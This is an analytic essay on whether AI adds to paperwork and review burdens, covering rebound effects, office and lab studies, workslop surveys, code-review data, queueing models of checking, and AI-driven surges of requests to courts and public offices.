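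Wolfe (2011), in *Beyond "green buildings"*, treats the paperless office as a demonstration of Jevons's argument and warns that more efficient record-keeping may lead archives to use more resources. The sociologist Richard York had doubts about the argument, according to a column in the newspaper Connect Savannah. He pointed out in 2006 that computers had not made paper cheaper but had offered a cheaper alternative, which ought to have reduced paper use. The two views are compatible if computers made messages cheaper, since people sent far more of them and printed some.

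Paper use eventually fell. An industry report quoted by Conversable Economist says North American consumption dropped by 24% between 2006 and 2009, mainly because of the financial crisis, although the figure includes newsprint and other paper that offices do not use. *The paperless office twenty years later* (Briscoe, 2022) used United Nations data to show that consumption had since levelled off worldwide and begun to decline in most regions. Briscoe attributes the change to smartphones, mobile internet and the time people needed to change their habits.

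The rise and later fall in paper use are weak evidence for either critics of AI or optimists, because paper use tracked the number of documents only while people printed a steady share of them. An executive who stopped printing her emails did not necessarily receive fewer. The history does show that a rebound measured in a technology's first decade may not last, and that people can take twenty years to drop a habit the technology has made unnecessary.

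Medical notes are a better test of length, because the number of notes depends mostly on the number of visits. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analysed nearly 3 million notes from one American academic medical centre. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The share of text identical to the patient's previous note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

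Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of what doctors added. Repeated text grew from about 190 words to about 380, while new text grew from about 210 to 265. So roughly three quarters of the extra length was repetition, which takes almost no effort to add to an electronic record because software can copy it. The next doctor still needs about a minute to read the additional 241 words, or longer if she has to work out which of them are new. Billing requirements and the fear of lawsuits may also have lengthened the notes, and the figures do not separate these causes.

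AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, have had mixed effects on note length. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reviewed six studies and found that documentation took less time, but some notes grew by 30 to 50 words per entry. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), family doctors' notes were longer in most sections but had more substance in only two, the signs and the plan. However, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) reports that emergency doctors' notes were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. AI drafting does not have to make notes longer, and emergency departments have strong reasons to want short ones.

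### Professionals who do their own clerical work

Computers also changed who did the paperwork. Between 1985 and 1994, the economist Peter Sassone studied 20 departments in five large American companies, where 1,719 employees kept diaries of their working time. He sorted each task by the most junior person who could reasonably do it (*Office Productivity*, 1996). Managers spent 30% of their time on management and 17% on technical or administrative support work. Senior professionals, such as experienced engineers, spent 42% on work at their own level and 24% on support.

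Sassone gave several reasons, including firms' habit of protecting professional jobs when they cut staff. Another was that many firms paid for their new computer systems by dismissing support staff, expecting software to do the typing and filing. The software sped up some of these tasks, but by less than the firms had hoped, and managers and professionals did the remaining work. In a typical department, this meant that someone who cost the company $60,000 a year was doing the work of someone who cost $25,000.

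Sassone illustrated the problem with a model office of 4 managers, 20 professionals and 12 support workers. Each hour of managerial or professional work creates two hours of support work, and the managers and professionals do whatever the support workers cannot. He then changed one or two things at a time and recalculated how much professional work the office could complete.

| Change to the office | Professional work completed |
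|---|---|
| Half the support workers leave | −20% |
| Half the support workers leave, and software makes support work 25% more efficient | −5% |
| Software makes professional work 25% more efficient | +7% |
| The office abolishes a quarter of its support work | +23% |

Making the professionals a quarter more efficient raises their output by only 7%, because they create extra support work that they must do themselves. Abolishing a quarter of the support work, for example by dropping reports of little value, raises output about three times as much. A firm that gives AI to its engineers without changing its reporting requirements should therefore expect a smaller gain in output than it hoped for.

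But the whole result depends on the assumed two hours of support. The diaries also recorded how people worked only after computers arrived, so the claim that computers caused the imbalance relies on Sassone's observations and his conversations with managers. His best-known estimate is that a typical department could save about 15% of its payroll by hiring more support staff and fewer professionals. That estimate also assumes that everyone's unproductive time falls from about 13% to 5%.

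AI can do much of the support work itself, so adopting it is more like hiring clerks than buying word processors, which still needed a person to type. In Sassone's model, six extra support workers raise professional output by 20% and payroll by 8%. AI that did the same work for less money would be better value. But a firm that dismisses its administrators before the software can replace them would repeat the mistake Sassone described.

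### New tasks around the machine

Automation can also create new work. In *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues (2023) used observation, interviews and a survey to study researchers in synthetic biology, a field that redesigns organisms to give them new abilities. The laboratories used robots to handle large numbers of samples and machine learning to analyse the results, partly to free scientists from repetitive work.

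Scientists who used robots still had repetitive work to do, according to the University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* The robots allowed them to test more hypotheses and more variations of each experiment, which produced more data to check, standardise and share. Someone also had to prepare, supervise and repair the robots, and teach them procedures that people used to do by hand. The researchers who studied them called the extra working time these tasks required "amplification" and the change in the kinds of task "diversification".

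These tasks were easy to overlook. In the World Economic Forum article *AI could make more work for us, instead of simplifying our lives*, Barbara Ribeiro notes that science rewards publications and grants, not hours spent cleaning data. Managers spent less time in the laboratory and were unlikely to know how long the tasks took. The scientists who did them rated their own workload higher than their superiors'.

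Little of this work is pointless, however. Checking data is overhead, but it supports experiments that the laboratory could not have run without robots. If a robot runs twenty times as many experiments and doubles the hours of checking, each experiment needs a tenth as much checking as before. Ribeiro and her colleagues showed that the chores persisted and changed, which refutes the promise that automation would remove them. That finding does not settle whether the chores were worth the time.

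### A technology company in 2025

The most detailed account of the same effect with generative AI comes from Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they watched people work on site two days a week. They also held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. In a university interview with Laura Counts, Ye said that she and Ranganathan began without a fixed view of whether AI increases or reduces work.

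They found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Work expanded in three ways:

- People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted.
- Work spread into breaks, because starting a task took only a prompt. Employees sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening.
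- People kept several tasks going at once. Some ran multiple AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

*In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an employee who had expected to save time and work less but told researchers, "You just work the same amount or even more." In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an extract that describes constant switching of attention, frequent checking of AI output and a growing number of open tasks. He recognised this from his own programming, which left him mentally drained after an hour or two.

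Employees often enjoyed the work while doing it, and talked about momentum and being able to do more. When they looked back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye told Counts that when people produce more, others can come to expect it, until the voluntary effort becomes the standard. The same could happen to paperwork. The first manager who attaches a ten-page analysis to a budget request looks thorough, but once everyone does it, a manager who sends one page looks careless, even if the finance department wants to read only one page.

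The research is still in progress and covers one technology company, without comparing it to a similar firm that doesn't use AI. Employees might have worked harder in 2025 for other reasons, such as a deadline or a competitor, and the researchers relied partly on people's memories of their work before AI. Seeing someone type a prompt at lunch also doesn't establish how many more hours she works in a month. A much larger Danish study of employment records found almost no change in recorded hours. Both findings could be right if people fit more work into the same day, or if payroll records don't include time spent writing prompts in the evening.

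### More work or more paperwork

Most of the work the Berkeley study describes is not administration, although critics often cite the study as evidence that AI creates busywork. A designer who builds a working prototype instead of a sketch is doing more of the organization's main work, and so is a scientist who tests more hypotheses. If an engineer then has to review the designer's code, that review is overhead, though it may well be worth the time.

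Main work tends to create overhead, as in Sassone's model, so total hours of paperwork are a misleading measure of bureaucracy. A software team that releases 10 features a month and spends 20 hours on status reports has 2 hours of overhead per feature. If AI lets it release 20 features with 40 hours of reports, the paperwork has doubled but the team is no more bureaucratic. If it releases 12 features with 40 hours of reports, the overhead has risen to 3.3 hours per feature, which would support the critics' view that AI adds to bureaucracy.

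By this standard, the repeated text in medical notes is the clearest example of added paperwork in the evidence so far. The notes grew by 60% without a comparable rise in new text, and somebody still has to read or skip the repetition. The ratio is unknown for paper use and the Berkeley interviews, because nobody measured what the extra documents or tasks achieved. Both are evidence that people produce more of whatever becomes easier to produce, but not that the extra output is worthless.

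### If machines make checking cheap

So far, AI has not reduced the time needed to read a document. This may be changing, because AI can also evaluate documents. TypeSafe AI sells a model called Jev, named after Jevons, that makes quick, structured decisions, such as whether a document passes a check. The company argues that people will find many new uses for machine intelligence as it gets cheaper.

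Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, uses that argument to hypothesise that if machine evaluation becomes cheap and fast enough, firms will evaluate far more than they do now, rather than just doing their existing checks for less money. A firm that now checks a sample of 10% of its transactions could check all of them. It could assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, or check work continuously instead of once at the end. It could also have one machine check another's evaluations.

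Hill's hypothesis applies only if the firm wanted more checking than it could afford and the other costs do not cancel the saving. Those costs include paying people to choose the criteria, assemble the evidence and deal with the cases that the machine flags. If they are high, if the law requires a human decision, or if managers do not trust the results, the amount of checking may hardly rise. Hill proposes the hypothesis for testing and has no measurements yet.

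Even when a machine does all the routine checks, people may end up spending more time on review. If a firm has 10,000 transactions a month and its clerks check 1,000 of them at 5 minutes each, the work takes 83 hours. Suppose a machine now checks all 10,000 and the clerks review only the ones it flags, which take 20 minutes each because the easy cases are gone. The clerks would spend 67 hours a month if the machine flagged 2% of transactions, and 100 hours if it flagged 3%. The break-even point is 2.5%, so whether the machine saves the clerks time depends on the threshold set for flagging.

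The clerks' extra hours could still be worthwhile, because the old system left 9,000 of the transactions unchecked and some of those may have been fraudulent. Cheap evaluation would also let the auditors Michael Power described examine much more of the work itself, and organisations could then drop some of the records they keep only for audits.

More evaluations do not always provide more information, though. Hill cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine AI judges, from seven families of models, provided about as much information as two independent ones because they tended to make the same mistakes. A firm that bought nine evaluations of every proposal would have nine sets of scores for its managers to read and explain, but little more assurance than from two independent judges.

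## Checking and correcting AI-written work

Checking time is how long a person needs to read, verify and correct work produced by someone else or by a machine. The calculations about cheaper documents used a fixed reading time for each report. In practice, the time a careful reader needs depends on how likely the report is to be wrong, how much harm a missed mistake would do, and how many other reports are waiting.

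### Why checking differs from writing

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why checking is hard. The writer of a report knows which facts she looked up and which she guessed, but a checker gets only the finished text and has to decide what to verify without knowing where an error might be or what it would look like. If the checker finds nothing after an hour, she can't tell whether the report is sound or she has looked in the wrong places.

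When a person writes a report in a hurry, it tends to have typos and gaps, so a checker knows where to look. Feigh compares AI to a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. People are also more inclined to believe text that is easy to read, and they remember and understand what they read less well than what they produce themselves. A manager who approves an AI draft may therefore know less about its subject than if she had written it, and she needs that knowledge to spot mistakes.

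Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. Airport screeners overlook unusual threats more often than common ones, because they get used to finding nothing. When a checker finds an error, she has to correct it and then check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error in an AI suggestion when fixing it took more work.

Feigh accepts that AI has produced real gains in office work, and that the evidence does not establish a universal "tax" on it. Her most striking figure is from a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR, a research organisation, ran the trial in 2025 with 16 programmers and 246 tasks, according to SmarterArticles' *Botsitting* (2026), a blog post. The tools dated from early 2025, and current models are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026. The trial is more useful as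 a warning about surveys, because the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

### How a review queue behaves

Suppose a manager reviews every report before it goes to a client. If her staff start using AI and send her more reports, clients may wait longer even though she works as fast as before. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the average wait, which mathematicians call the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

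W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

W is the average time a report waits before its review begins, and s is the average time a review takes. ρ (rho) is the share of her time that the manager spends reviewing, which equals the number of reports arriving per day multiplied by s. c² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is zero if every review takes equally long. The formula assumes that reports arrive at random moments and that one person reviews them in order.

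A new report has to wait for the review in progress, if there is one, and then for the reports already in the queue. Let W be the average wait and R the average time left on a review in progress. The manager is busy a share ρ of the time, so the review in progress adds ρR to the average wait. The queue adds ρW, because its average length is W times the arrival rate and each report takes s to review. So W = ρR + ρW, which rearranges to W = ρR / (1 − ρ).

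R is usually longer than half of an average review, because a report is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. If half of the reviews take 10 minutes and half take 90, the manager spends 90% of her reviewing time on the long ones, so the average time left is 41 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for half of an average review. In general, R = s(1 + c²)/2, which gives the formula above.

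A reviewer who can handle 10 reports a day spends a tenth of a day on each. If 8 arrive a day, she is busy 80% of the time. With c² equal to 1, the average wait is 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 days. If 9.5 arrive a day, she is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is 19 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.9 days. Daily arrivals have risen by 19%, but the wait is nearly five times as long, and the average pile on her desk has grown from about 3 reports to about 18.

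| Reports arriving per day | Share of time busy | Wait in days if c² = 0 | If c² = 1 | If c² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 or more | 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Most of this delay is time clients spend waiting, since the additional reports take the manager only 72 minutes of an eight-hour day to review. If a tool cut the average review from 48 minutes to just under 42, that small improvement would return the wait to 0.4 days, even with 9.5 reports arriving a day.

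### Faster work and longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use the same formula in *Queue & AI* to show that AI can reduce the average time a task takes and still make tasks wait longer. In their example, a team takes an average of 60 minutes to do a task by hand, and the times vary little (c² = 0.10). With AI, a team member spends 30 minutes reviewing each draft. She misses a mistake in 15% of drafts, and each of these later takes about 140 minutes to repair. The average falls to 30 + 0.15 × 140 = 51 minutes, but the times vary far more (c² = 1.25).

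| How busy the team would be without AI | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 76% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 90% | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when the team has time to spare and shortens it when the team is nearly overloaded. Any reduction in average time helps a busy team more, because it moves the team away from the point where the queue grows without limit.

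The harm in this example is slight, however. At 50% load, AI adds nine minutes of waiting and removes nine minutes of work, so the time from a task's arrival to its completion hardly changes. AI does not lengthen that total by more than about a minute at any load. Rarer but much worse mistakes would cause longer delays. If only 1% of drafts needed repair and each repair took 35 hours, the average work per task would still be 51 minutes, but at 50% load tasks would wait more than five and a half hours on average because some would be queued behind a long repair. A sensible team would set that repair aside and finish the small tasks first, but the model does not include this option.

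Bartolucci and Vivo invented these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, but their practical advice is sound. An organisation that wants to know whether AI saves time should keep tracking each task after the writer hands it over, and count the hours spent on it when it comes back.

### The workslop survey

When AI saves one person time on a document, someone else often has to check it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. They had to verify claims or read through needlessly long text because the sender had not checked or shortened it. A few complained about colleagues who attach a warning that the text comes from AI and needs checking. One wrote that "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

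The best-known figures on workslop come from a September 2025 online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and that each case took about two hours to resolve. It estimates the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

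Those two sums match if the $186 a month applies only to the 40% of employees who received workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $75 a month. If it applied to every employee, the total for 10,000 employees would be $22 million a year.

AI also accounts for only part of the two hours. Alex Liebscher, a senior research scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that a case takes about 20 minutes longer than it would if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, respondents would have spent about five sixths of the time on their colleague's work anyway, and the extra cost to a company of 10,000 is closer to $1.5 million a year than $9 million. The company would save time overall if the average sender saved more than 20 minutes by using AI, but the survey figures do not include the time senders save.

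Even the 20 minutes is a difficult estimate from memory, because respondents had to imagine how long a document would have taken them if a colleague had written it differently. They also had to guess whether the colleague had used AI, and people may now blame AI for faults in a bad report that they would once have put down to laziness. BetterUp has a reason to publicise large numbers, since the page that presents them also advertises its platform as a way to turn AI investments into better performance.

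The survey is better evidence about relations between colleagues, because respondents know their own opinions better than they know the length of a hypothetical document. Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, reports that half of respondents thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability, and nearly a third said they were less willing to work with that person again. The loss of trust could also add to the time spent checking, because a manager who has found one bad report from a colleague is likely to read the next one more slowly.

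### The Work AI Index

Glean, which sells AI software for finding and using a company's internal information, surveyed 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia for its Work AI Index. According to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week, more than a quarter of a normal working week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week giving the tools background information, supervising them, and finding and cleaning up mistakes, work that Glean's researchers call "botsitting".

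SmarterArticles concludes that about six of every ten hours saved go on this upkeep, which would leave 4.6 of the 11 hours. That is right only if workers reported the 11 hours before subtracting the upkeep. If they were thinking of how much earlier they finish their work, they had already subtracted it, and the full 11 hours remain. The upkeep also includes work other than checking, such as explaining to an AI tool what a client wants. This is like briefing a colleague, which few people would call wasted time.

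Both numbers rely on people's memories, and METR's programmers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. The workers answered in December 2025 and January 2026, so the tools they described are now almost a year old. Glean blames disappointing results on AI tools lacking context about the company, and it has a commercial interest in that explanation because its own software is meant to supply that context.

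Glean also reported a result that is harder to explain as marketing. Although 87% of workers used AI, only 13% thought it had significantly improved their company's performance. Most employees are poorly placed to judge that, but the gap is what one would expect if people save time on drafts and lose some of it elsewhere. The report also says 69% admitted to passing on AI output that they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not stand behind. If that is accurate, time spent checking is a poor measure of how much checking the work needed, because many people skip it.

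### What programmers produced

Software companies record every code change and review, so researchers do not have to rely on people's memories. The most detailed account is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which follows 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed.

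The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

Reviewers, however, had about twice as much to look at. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If reviewing each change had taken as long as before, reviewers would have needed to double the time they spent on it. Instead, the company changed how it checked code:

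| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by software | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and approved more of the rest without comment. For every 100 changes in early 2025, 11 had no human review. When the volume had grown to 310 changes, about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

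So, contrary to what critics would predict, checking did not use up the time that developers saved by writing code with AI. The company avoided that by having people check less, and the reversal rate suggests that this did no immediate harm. Perhaps software caught the important mistakes, or human reviewers had never caught many. But the reversal rate counts only faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo, so it would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years. Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than similar changes written without it, which is a sign of strain.

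He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold increase to AI, because much of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time and could have had other causes. They consider the company a near-ideal case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and the monthly bill for one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

Developers can double their code changes without doubling the useful software they produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier and measured output at several stages, including commits (small saved changes), pull requests (proposals to add changes to the main version) and releases (versions that other people can install).

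| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all types of AI coding tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The increase shrinks as the work gets closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally at the start, the output of a stage is

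Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the previous stage, H is human effort, and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. With X and H both at 1, Y is 1. Doubling X raises Y by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. To get further, the team needs more human effort or tools that make that effort go further.

Checking is only one possible bottleneck. A team may release one new version a month because its customers don't want more than that, and put more into each version. Developers also have to decide what to build and persuade people to use it. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and her colleagues rightly do not blame reviewers for this. They cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have not found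 them.

### How checking cost falls as models improve

All of these studies used models older than the best ones available in late 2026. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a more recent test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and people graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

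As models become more reliable, checking should take less time, and Bartolucci and Vivo show how much less. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability π, and each further hour of review removes a constant share of the remaining risk. After r hours, the chance that an error remains is πe^(−κr), where κ (kappa) measures how good the reviewer is at finding errors. If a missed error costs K and an hour of review costs θ (theta), the total expected cost is

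θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The cost is lowest when another minute of review costs as much as the errors it would prevent. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = ln(κKπ/θ) / κ

as long as π is greater than θ/(κK). Below that threshold, checking costs more than it saves and the reviewer should pass the draft unread.

For example, suppose κ is 2, so half an hour of review removes 63% of the risk, and a missed error takes 10 hours to fix. An hour of review counts as one hour when the team is quiet, but as two when it is busy, because other work has to wait.

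| Chance that a draft contains an error | Best review time when quiet | Best review time when busy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 20% | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 10% | 21 minutes | None |
| 5% | None | None |

Each time a better model halves the chance of an error, the quiet team saves 21 minutes per draft, until checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, clients do not get better work, because the team takes the whole improvement as saved time. After the best amount of review, 5% of drafts still contain an error, whether they started with a 40% or a 10% chance of one. When the team is busy, it checks less and lets through errors in 10% of drafts. Checking less when busy is a rational version of what happened at the software company, where people reviewed a smaller share of the code as the volume rose.

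The saving in review time comes later where mistakes are more serious. If a missed error wastes 1,000 hours instead of 10, a draft with a 5% chance of error justifies 2.3 hours of review, and the chance of error below which it can be passed unread drops to 0.05%. Where the law requires a person to look at every case, review time cannot fall to zero however good the model is.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows how reliable the model is and stays equally alert as errors become rarer. Feigh gives reasons to doubt both assumptions: people tend to see an AI tool as either capable or incapable, and they grow less vigilant when it is usually right. If each review takes 30 minutes, a reviewer who misses nothing finds an error every two and a half hours when one draft in five contains one, but only every 50 hours when one in a hundred does. When errors are that rare, a firm may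 do better to have the reviewer read a sample closely than skim every draft.

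## Requests to public offices and courts

The law obliges courts and many public offices to deal with every valid request, so they cannot decide to check fewer when they receive too many, as a company might with drafts. The judges' association NRV (2026) points out, for example, that German judges have to examine AI-written submissions carefully too. In the past, many requests were never made because writing them took too much effort.

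### Effort as a form of rationing

If p is the chance that an application succeeds, B is the value of the benefit and c is the cost of applying in time, money and worry, a person has reason to apply when

pB > c

Someone with a 30% chance of winning €200 can expect €60 on average. She may not give up a weekend for that, but she will probably spend ten minutes on it. Even modest reductions in effort can lead to many more requests. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*.

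Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that making people put effort into applying can help an office target a benefit without investigating anybody. Economists call a burden of this kind, such as a long queue or a difficult form, an ordeal if people must bear it to qualify for a benefit and it helps nobody directly. Eyal and Herlitz quote Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, in which one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If applying takes 11 units from each applicant, the second person doesn't apply and the first still gains 89.

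This works only if the ordeal is about equally hard for both people. Suppose the person who would gain 100 reads poorly, so the form is a burden of 120 to her, while the other is a retired accountant for whom the burden is only 5. The form then keeps out the person who would benefit more. A written ordeal favors people who write easily, and they are often not the people in greatest need.

AI weakens this filter for everyone. If it reduces the effort of filling in the form to 1 unit, both people apply. The office then receives twice as many applications, including one from the woman it should already have been helping. It may also run short of money even if every claim is valid, because some government bodies, including Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, budget for the number of people who usually claim a benefit, not for everyone who qualifies.

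Piedrahita and others (2026) describe a "congested bureaucracy", in which AI removes the friction that used to limit requests. When paperwork no longer deters people from applying, long queues may, because people give up if they expect to wait too long. But willingness to wait is a poor test of need. A tenant who needs her rent paid this month loses most of the value of a benefit that arrives in six months, while a landlord disputing a tax bill can wait.

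### The flooding dataset

Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan define flooding as an AI-enabled surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains the office receiving them. To look for it, they had a language model search the web for services that might be affected in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to immigration. The model suggested 2,288, and they passed 2,210 of these to further rounds of automated research. A person reviewed each recommendation to keep or remove a case.

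Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make the request easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change. Only 84 cases in 11 countries, or 3.7% of the candidates, met all three conditions. The last condition excluded the most candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

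| Type of surge | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More requests only | 8 | 10% |
| Longer or more complex requests only | 34 | 40% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |

Nine in ten cases therefore involved longer or more complicated requests, and six in ten involved more requests. In 87% of cases, the cause was text written by a language model and submitted by a person in the usual way. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own. But they acknowledge that their method favours text, because officials may recognise a letter written by AI but can't tell a form filled in by AI from any other.

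They also warn that the dataset cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some surges began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They think so many separate sources are unlikely to all be wrong to blame AI. But the sources may not be very independent, because officials read the same news, and an overloaded office has reason to blame something other than its own management. The strain has been moderate so far. The dataset is good evidence that AI-written requests are reaching many kinds of office, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason those offices are busy.

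### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. People can bring a case without a lawyer and seldom have to pay costs. A full case at the social court in Duisburg takes more than a year on average, so someone who cannot wait may also file an urgent application for a temporary decision. They must show that the matter is urgent and that their claim is more likely valid than not.

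Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) records 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up 53% from 705 the year before. Most of the rise came in the second half of the year, and many applicants had no lawyer. The court believes that they used AI to overcome language barriers or because they could not find a specialist lawyer. Specialists in social law are scarce. A question to the federal government published by the Bundestag lists 1,619 of them, compared with 11,314 in employment law. The resulting filings are often extremely long, and judges regularly find laws and rulings in them that do not exist.

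A longer view makes the surge look less dramatic:

| New cases at the Duisburg court | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13,343 | 9,570 | 10,850 |
| Urgent applications about basic income support | 1,273 | 503 | 728 |

The Duisburg court was busier in 2016, before people could use chatbots to write for them. The decline before the surge was nationwide. The welfare association VdK (2026) reports that new cases at Germany's social courts fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024. But Duisburg also lost staff, and new cases per full-time judge rose from 305 to 369 in a single year, slightly more than in 2020.

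The court closed 8% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and its backlog grew by 4%. The average full case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the court's complaints. The average includes only closed cases, so it can fall while difficult cases pile up.

At Germany's social courts, full cases rose by 10% and urgent cases by 47% in 2025, according to a survey cited in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55% rise in caseload at some social courts. That is close to the national rise in urgent cases but far above the rise in all cases, which was 15.6% at Berlin's social court, for example (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026).

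The surge has since accelerated. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent cases against job centres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% between January and July 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. In an interview for *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026), the president of the Federal Social Court blamed AI and warned that the cases could paralyse the courts. Advocacy groups cited by Sell instead say that job centres are making harsher decisions. Both explanations could be true, but nobody can say how much each contributes because the courts do not count AI-written filings.

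### Information requests and property valuations

The Australian government received more freedom-of-information requests and attributed the increase to AI. It considered bringing back a filing fee. A fee would discourage people who send hundreds of automated requests, but it would also apply to a pensioner who wants to see her own file, unless the government exempted her.

Dutch municipalities had a similar problem with objections to property valuations, which determine how much tax an owner pays. Owners who win an objection save money, so they have a strong incentive to file, and objections became more numerous and more complex. A narrower reform stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of objection, which made mass filing less profitable but left homeowners free to object themselves.

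The Dutch case also shows why AI is hard to isolate as a cause. Long before language models existed, claims companies were sending template claims in bulk for flight delays, injuries and other matters. AI makes this business cheaper to run, but the business depends on somebody paying for successful claims.

### People who represent themselves in US federal courts

The best figures on requests come from the United States. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

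| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party |
|---|---|
| Average, 2005–2022 | 23,210 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |

Shah and Levy use a simple model of the choice between hiring a lawyer and filing alone. Let V be what a lawyer is worth to a client, counting both the better result and the effort saved, and let P be the lawyer's price. People hire a lawyer when V is at least P. AI makes it easier to do the work alone, which lowers V by an amount a. If F(x) is the share of people for whom a lawyer was worth less than x before AI, the share who represent themselves rises from F(P) to F(P + a). For example, someone who valued a $5,000 lawyer at $6,000 would have hired one. If AI makes her own efforts worth $1,500 more to her, the lawyer is worth only $4,500, and she files alone.

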